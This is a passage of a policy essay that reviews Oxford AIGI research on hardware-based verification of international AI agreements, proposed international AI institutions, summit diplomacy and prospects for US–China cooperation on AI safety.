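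The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not on the total number of records. If A ran a million jobs, the same forbidden run would make up 0.1% of the records, and 300 checks would catch it about 26% of the time. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* to calculate that 3,200 checks would detect false records at this rate with 96% confidence.

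The calculation assumes complete records, random selection and reliable checks. If A can run the 1,000 jobs without leaving any record, sampling won't find them. If A can predict which records B will choose, it can make sure those are true. And if a check exposes a false record only half the time, the chance of catching A with 300 checks falls from 95% to about 78%. Random selection is probably the easiest condition to meet, because two parties who distrust each other can generate random numbers together. Two AIGI papers from April 2026 deal with the other two conditions.

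### Recording what enters and leaves

To help ensure that the records are complete, Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" through which all traffic between a data centre and the outside world would have to pass. The device computes hashes of the traffic as commitments to its content and sends only these hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the content in case the verifier asks for a check.

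An operator could try to smuggle information out in ways that these hashes miss. Data travels over networks in packets, whose headers have fields that the sender can fill fairly freely. The timing of packets can also carry a message. The gateway therefore overwrites the free fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them too. Each side therefore commits to its own numbers before either reveals them, and the gateway combines the two sets.

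The operator also needs to know that the device sends the verifier only hashes. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check without letting it interfere with them. As a result, the device contains no processor that both sides must trust.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI models' answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, and small numerical differences make it hard to reproduce an answer exactly, so an operator could hide information in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token, a word or part of a word. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that is about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity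 and the operator controls every answer. Faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day. Software that makes a model's calculations exactly repeatable would shrink the main leak, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released such software for one of its large models.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the design in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,000 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built devices that clean up packet headers at that speed. The design also depends on physical monitoring to ensure that data cannot leave the building another way, such as through a hidden radio transmitter.

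A more basic gap for states A and B is that the gateway records traffic, not computation. If A trained the forbidden model and used it only inside the data centre, the few short conclusions it needed to send out might go unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues suggest further taps on the connections between the chips, which would capture data from the computation itself.

### Trusting the chips

Checks on an agreement can be unreliable if the chips that perform them have been compromised. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways an attacker could compromise a chip between design and final production. According to Cankaya and colleagues, these include inserting malicious components into designs licensed from other companies, secretly changing the chemical make-up of transistors, and swapping one piece of silicon for another during packaging.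 Nobody can patch such flaws once the chip is in use.

Ilhan and colleagues find that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral third parties could verify production, using data-sharing methods that protect manufacturers' secrets. Whether leading chipmakers would accept this is uncertain. Harack and colleagues had predicted intense resistance from these companies and their home governments to any process that might reveal trade secrets.

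Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey as a reason to design a gateway that does not need chips that both sides trust. This solves the problem only for the gateway, because the neutral data centre still has to run tests on both sides' secrets. They suggest the data centre could repeat the operator's computations on untrusted chips if similar network taps controlled what data left the building.

### The Hardware AI Governance Lab

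Cankaya and Ilhan are research affiliates of AIGI's Hardware AI Governance Lab, which Awad and Trager direct. Harack, the lab's co-founder and research lead, also worked on the semiconductor paper and has a background in international relations, semiconductor physics and software engineering.

The lab plans to turn governance ideas into hardware designs and then into early prototypes. According to AIGI's page for the lab, it will also investigate whether hardware can enforce some rules directly, and how agreements can work without interrupting AI systems already in use. Avoiding interruptions is important because few governments would accept a device that let a rival switch off the software their hospitals or banks use.

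The lab expected to release its first "hardware governance design profile" in late 2026, as a foundation for later research and prototypes. AIGI's publications page did not list one on 5 December 2026, and its most recent papers on verification were the two from April.

### Hidden sites, tampering and other objections

A state could avoid the scheme by doing forbidden work at an undeclared site. The gateway paper leaves this problem aside. Harack and colleagues would rely on intelligence, data on electricity use and the concentration of the chip industry. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production. Other states can therefore estimate how many chips a country has and compare the figure with what it declares. Secret chip production would undermine the estimate, as would powerful consumer graphics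 cards, some of which are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that a verification regime is only as robust as its weakest part. They outline six layers of verification, each with a mechanism for every part of the task, including the search for hidden computing.

Tampering is a problem even at declared sites. Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. Harack and colleagues propose combining such chips with inspection and constant monitoring. Devices could also be required to answer an encrypted signal every few seconds, which would leave little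 time to modify them. However, AI chips break down so often that a missed reply would not prove tampering.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, places more emphasis on inspectors. Its report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that physical inspections can often replace the many ideal technical solutions that are not yet feasible. This seems to me the best available answer for the next few years. Inspectors could not examine millions of chips frequently, but they could check each site once and then recheck small, randomly chosen parts of it. One of the institute's researchers, Aaron Scher, co-wrote AIGI's report, so the institute's view is not fully independent. Its argument also assumes substantial political will, without which, according to Harack and colleagues, most AI computation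 will remain unverifiable.

The cost of verification is largely unknown. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and storage for the records to be a negligible part of a data centre's budget. Those estimates do not cover a neutral data centre or monitoring every site in a country. Harack argues that companies could save money if one system showed that they complied with industry standards, domestic law and treaties, but does not estimate how much.

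Governments could also misuse the hardware, a danger that Reuel and colleagues raised in their catalogue. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, reply that such technology can preserve privacy and avoid intrusive surveillance. The AIGI scheme protects states from each other, because the verifier sees only commitments and test results, but it does much less to protect people from their own government. The gateway design requires the operator to store the full content of its traffic for as long as the agreement demands, which for a chatbot company would include its customers' conversations. A government that could compel the company to open this archive would not need to break the cryptography, so the protection would have to come from domestic law.

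Better algorithms could weaken any limit based on compute. If the forbidden model needed only a tenth as much, state A could hide it in 100 jobs instead of 1,000, and B's 300 checks would catch it about 26% of the time instead of 95%. B could restore the 95% chance by making about 3,000 checks, but with enough progress, the run would fall below the limit and become legal. Harack and colleagues planned for rapid progress, and their scheme would also let states check rules on training data, on training methods or on what a finished model can do. The largest projects should remain visible for some time. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Smaller projects that catch up with an earlier frontier would be harder to find. An agreement that covered them would have to include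 older and weaker chips, which would make it much harder to implement.

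## International institutions, diplomacy and China

AIGI's international area deals with how states can reach agreements, which they must do before they need a way to check them. Its themes are sharing AI's benefits, reducing AI's risks and preventing war. AIGI names two obstacles to all three. Competition makes states wary of cooperating because they fear an unfair outcome or even violence. States also differ greatly in ideology, style of government and economic system, so a rule written for private companies in one country may not fit another where the state directs the industry.

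### Four possible institutions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks that states might need to perform together, from safety research to the control of chips, and groups them into four model institutions. Its co-authors included Trager and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Institution | Main task | Precedents | Main difficulties |
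|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin research, political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency | Slow standard-setting, persuading states to join |
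| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous technology, lack of local infrastructure |
| AI Safety Project | Give safety researchers compute and access to models | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Getting access to models, drawing researchers away from companies |

The commission's task looks the easiest politically, but it would have much less expertise and research to draw on than the climate panel. That panel's most recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues also expected broad representation to make the commission's findings more legitimate but agreement harder. They thought smaller, less official panels might respond faster.

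Ho and colleagues speculate that, besides spreading useful technology, the collaborative could offer access to its systems to states that accept stricter rules, and that a neutral coalition with strong AI could make a race between great powers less dangerous. But a system good enough to protect a country's infrastructure might also be good at attacking it, and wide access would make theft and misuse more likely. Poorer countries would also need training, infrastructure and local businesses to benefit much from access.

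The governance organization would achieve little unless states wanted to join. One incentive Ho and colleagues mention is a ban on AI imports from states outside the system. Trager, Ho and others detailed this idea in a separate report.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies or AI projects. Each state would regulate its own companies, and the IAIO would check that the state's laws met an agreed minimum and that its regulator enforced them. Aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering regulation already work in similar ways. The proposal leaves out military and intelligence uses of AI, where Trager and colleagues expected slower progress, so it would help to prevent war only indirectly.

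In the version they sketch, a state must require licences for frontier models trained with more than a certain amount of compute (for example, 10²⁴ operations), for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre may not provide compute to an unlicensed developer.

Suppose state C has adopted these rules and state D has not. The IAIO audits C, finds that its regulator does its job, and certifies C. C's companies can sell AI products in other certified states and remain eligible to buy chips from them. In D, a company trains a large model without a licence or a safety evaluation. Certified states refuse to import the model or any products developed with its help, even by a manufacturer in C. They also stop selling D the chips it needs for its next model. D's exporters and AI companies now have a reason to lobby for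 regulation, which the AI companies might otherwise have opposed.

C may be tempted to keep trading with D and leave the cost of enforcement to other states. International enforcement is often weak for this reason. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that C would risk its own certificate by letting in D's products. Enforcement, which states now have to organise, would then happen unless they organised to avoid it. A 2022 study of treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which Trager and colleagues cite, provides some evidence for linking agreements to trade. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects but that those with trade provisions were much more likely to succeed.

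The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design it, whereas airport officials know where a plane has come from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve. Restricting chips would be more practical.

### Poorer states, trade law and absent great powers

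A poor state could fail certification because it cannot afford a competent regulator, even if it wants strict rules. Trager and colleagues would let such a state ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly, leaving only legal penalties to national authorities. This would save money and might get the state into the market sooner. They also want states without frontier AI to have seats on the IAIO's board. These measures do more to reduce the cost of joining than to correct the imbalance of power. The board might reserve places for states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology, and those states would also know the most about the standards under discussion.

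Import bans could also conflict with trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let states restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, provided that the restriction is not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A ban might have to pass a "necessity test", which considers:

- how important the aim is
- how much the ban contributes to it
- how severely the ban restricts trade
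- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues think the controls would probably pass if they reduced risks from AI. A state that challenged a ban would probably dispute that it does so. It could argue, for instance, that using an unlicensed model to design a car doesn't make the car more dangerous.

Great powers that stay out are a more serious problem. Trager and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear power. Reserved board seats might attract them, as might using national regulators as a "firewall" to keep companies' technical secrets from international staff. If the great powers still refused, others could begin without them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could set up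 the IAIO and then use trade to draw in the rest.

This works only if the founders' markets and technology are valuable enough. A group without the United States would have little control over exports of AI chips, many of which American companies sell. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key market left the strict version of the scheme, others might follow, and the system could weaken or collapse.

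The record of similar bodies is encouraging but hard to interpret. According to Trager and colleagues, civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when states founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of this. The share of countries complying with the main international standards on money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but criminals may not have laundered less money as a result.

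### A partnership without the two leaders

More recent work from AIGI's network puts less weight on universal rules. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a group of middle-sized economies build frontier AI together. It starts from the concentration of the world's AI computing capacity, of which the United States has about 75%, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Seven of the paper's 29 authors, including the lead drafter, Charles Martinet, list AIGI as an affiliation.

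Abecassis and colleagues use the term "AI bridge powers" for countries that have substantial talent, data and compute but cannot stay at the frontier alone. A bridge power that relies on American or Chinese systems depends on suppliers that could cut off service, copy sensitive data or impose worse terms. If it limits its use of those systems, it may fall behind economically and militarily.

The economic case for a partnership is that training a model costs the same however many countries share the result, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $480 million in 2025, if costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. The leading computing cluster would cost about $20.6 billion. They include a warning from Epoch AI, the research group that produced much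 of the data, that the method has significant limitations.

The partnership would have a few core sites, to bring enough talent together, and would spread other work among its members. Members could contribute money, compute, data or staff and receive licences in return. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, with enough freedom to act quickly. A commitment to responsible development would help attract researchers. The partnership would pursue new methods that do not require matching American companies' spending.

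Members would get guaranteed, cheap access to the models, which their companies could adapt for particular industries. Members would also be harder to coerce and have more influence in negotiations about AI. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project that never reached the frontier would leave behind useful datasets, infrastructure and expertise, but they concede that only competitive models would solve the problem of dependence.

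Chips are the main weakness in this plan. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States. The EU plans to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. But Abecassis and colleagues say in their notes that the plan assumes continued access to advanced hardware, much of it from American companies. The partnership's members could therefore still depend on American chips even if they no longer needed American models.

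The evidence on talent is also weaker than it first appears. Abecassis and colleagues say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and that bridge powers could "call home" many of them. But the figure includes anyone born in those countries, however long they have lived in the United States, so it is a poor guide to how many would move.

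A bridge power could instead use open models, which anyone can download and run. Abecassis and colleagues reject this as a long-term strategy, partly because governments may stop developers from releasing the most capable models. They give inconsistent figures for how far behind open models are, with more than six months in one place and three months for some models in another. A shorter lag makes it harder to justify spending tens of billions of dollars on an alternative.

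International projects can also be slow. The blueprint draws on the experience of CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the fusion project ITER. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. In AI, a delay of even two years would be very damaging. Abecassis and colleagues recognise the need for speed, but every member that contributes money will want a say, which could slow decisions.

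*Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*, from September 2026, also considers the sharing of compute, this time through the G20. The G20 is a natural place to discuss fair access to compute because it brings together the United States, China and large developing economies such as India and Brazil, but its members include the rivals whose dominance the blueprint is meant to reduce.

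### Summits and the Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab

Governments have also discussed advanced AI at a series of summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) studied how to make the series last. They credited the summits with securing concrete commitments from governments and companies, according to a summary by IAPS, a think tank whose researcher Oliver Guest co-wrote the paper. The early results included an international scientific report on AI safety, which does part of the job Ho and colleagues had proposed for their commission.

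But the organisers were improvising, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wanted a more formal structure. They examined five parts of it: who hosts, what kind of secretariat supports the host, who takes part, who sets the agenda and how often the summits take place. They made six recommendations, drawing on the experience of other international bodies.

The follow-up, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), describes a series that had grown in scale and participation. The 2026 summit in Delhi led to a declaration and the announcement of future hosts. Meanwhile, the United Nations had set up its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Naming hosts early gives them time to prepare, which is progress on one of the five points. But growth alone does not provide a secretariat or a settled agenda, and a second forum at the United Nations adds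 to the crowded calendar that the 2025 memo identified as a problem.

Lucia Velasco and Reed Schuler, who are listed first on the 2026 briefing, direct the Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab. Schuler previously worked on climate diplomacy as a senior adviser to John Kerry, the US climate envoy. The lab starts from a comparison with nuclear security, climate and trade, which have experienced negotiators, established venues, regular informal contact and officials who remember earlier talks. AIGI says that those fields took decades to build this capacity and that AI diplomacy lacks it.

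The lab holds private round tables for senior diplomats and security officials, prepares briefings and research for them, and connects them with one another and with technical experts. Officials can use these meetings to consider options before their governments take formal positions. The lab also helps governments that lead diplomatic processes on AI to keep knowledge and momentum when one host hands over to the next. This support is a modest substitute for the permanent structure proposed in the 2025 memo, but a university can provide it without waiting for governments to agree.

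Private meetings leave little public evidence, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the lab makes a difference. The lab offers governments neutral support, but American or Chinese officials might reasonably question its neutrality because Velasco co-wrote the blueprint, which urges one group of countries to reduce its dependence on the United States and China.

### The China area

AIGI created its China research area because it believes there is little research on China's AI industry and regulation, and even fewer practical proposals based on such research. The group aims to explain Chinese policy, compare it with Western policy and find areas where governments or companies could agree. It also plans to advise decision-makers and to hold official and unofficial dialogues with Chinese participants.

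AIGI's page for this area does not list staff. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace do work that closely fits the area, and both also list AIGI as an affiliation. AIGI added *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* to its publications list in January 2025. Four months later it added the paper by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues on which kinds of technical work rivals could safely share.

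Bucknall and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017 China has also been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although most of those papers have no foreign co-authors. The two governments have cooperated much less. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did not discuss AI at a summit until 2023, and officials held their dedicated talks on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

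Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

To find comparable opportunities in AI, Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

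Shared protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident or good practice for safety frameworks, appear to carry the least risk. They mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. A state could, however, promote standards that suit its own companies. WTO rules favour international standards over domestic ones, and Bucknall and colleagues say this has given China a pretext for imposing telecommunications standards that benefit Chinese firms. They consider such abuse exceptional, but it is still relevant to Trager and colleagues' defence of certification, which relies partly on the same WTO preference.

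Bucknall and colleagues also rate research on verification favourably, because confirming a claim about a system usually does not make the system more capable. But joint work on hardware could reveal details of each side's chips, and a partner could build in a secret way to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

They are more cautious about shared infrastructure and evaluations. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train dangerous models. Evaluators try to get the best performance out of a model, so their methods can also be used to improve it. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers now include the instruction in their reasoning models. Tests for bias or false statements are easier to share than tests for skill at cyberattacks.

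Bucknall and colleagues base these judgments on reasoning rather than measurement, and they do not weigh the risks against the benefits of cooperation. Cooperation in a safe area could still achieve little. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation. Chinese officials might see the risks differently, especially in verification, where inspectors could learn about data centres that run on Chinese-made chips.

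In July 2025, AIGI co-hosted a workshop on AI emergencies during the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with partners including Tsinghua University and Concordia AI. According to the AIGI newsletter, experts from Britain, the United States and China discussed new risks, early warning signs and ways to respond to a disaster caused by advanced AI. Emergencies are a promising subject because countries can benefit from a warning without accepting limits on their own AI. AIGI also brought Chinese and Western legal scholars to Oxford to discuss AI regulation.

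AIGI assumes that both cooperation and competition shape relations between China and the West on AI, and evidence from 2025 supports this. Bucknall and colleagues describe joint research continuing alongside American export controls, which restrict China's access to the most advanced chips in order to protect an American lead in AI. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues noted that American start-ups were increasingly adopting Chinese open models.

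Researchers and companies in the United States and China kept using each other's ideas and models while Washington restricted the chip trade. These links are weak evidence of whether the two governments could agree on safety. Joint work on protocols or emergency warnings would not require either side to share advanced chips, and it would be easier to defend at home than shared computing or joint tests of dangerous capabilities.
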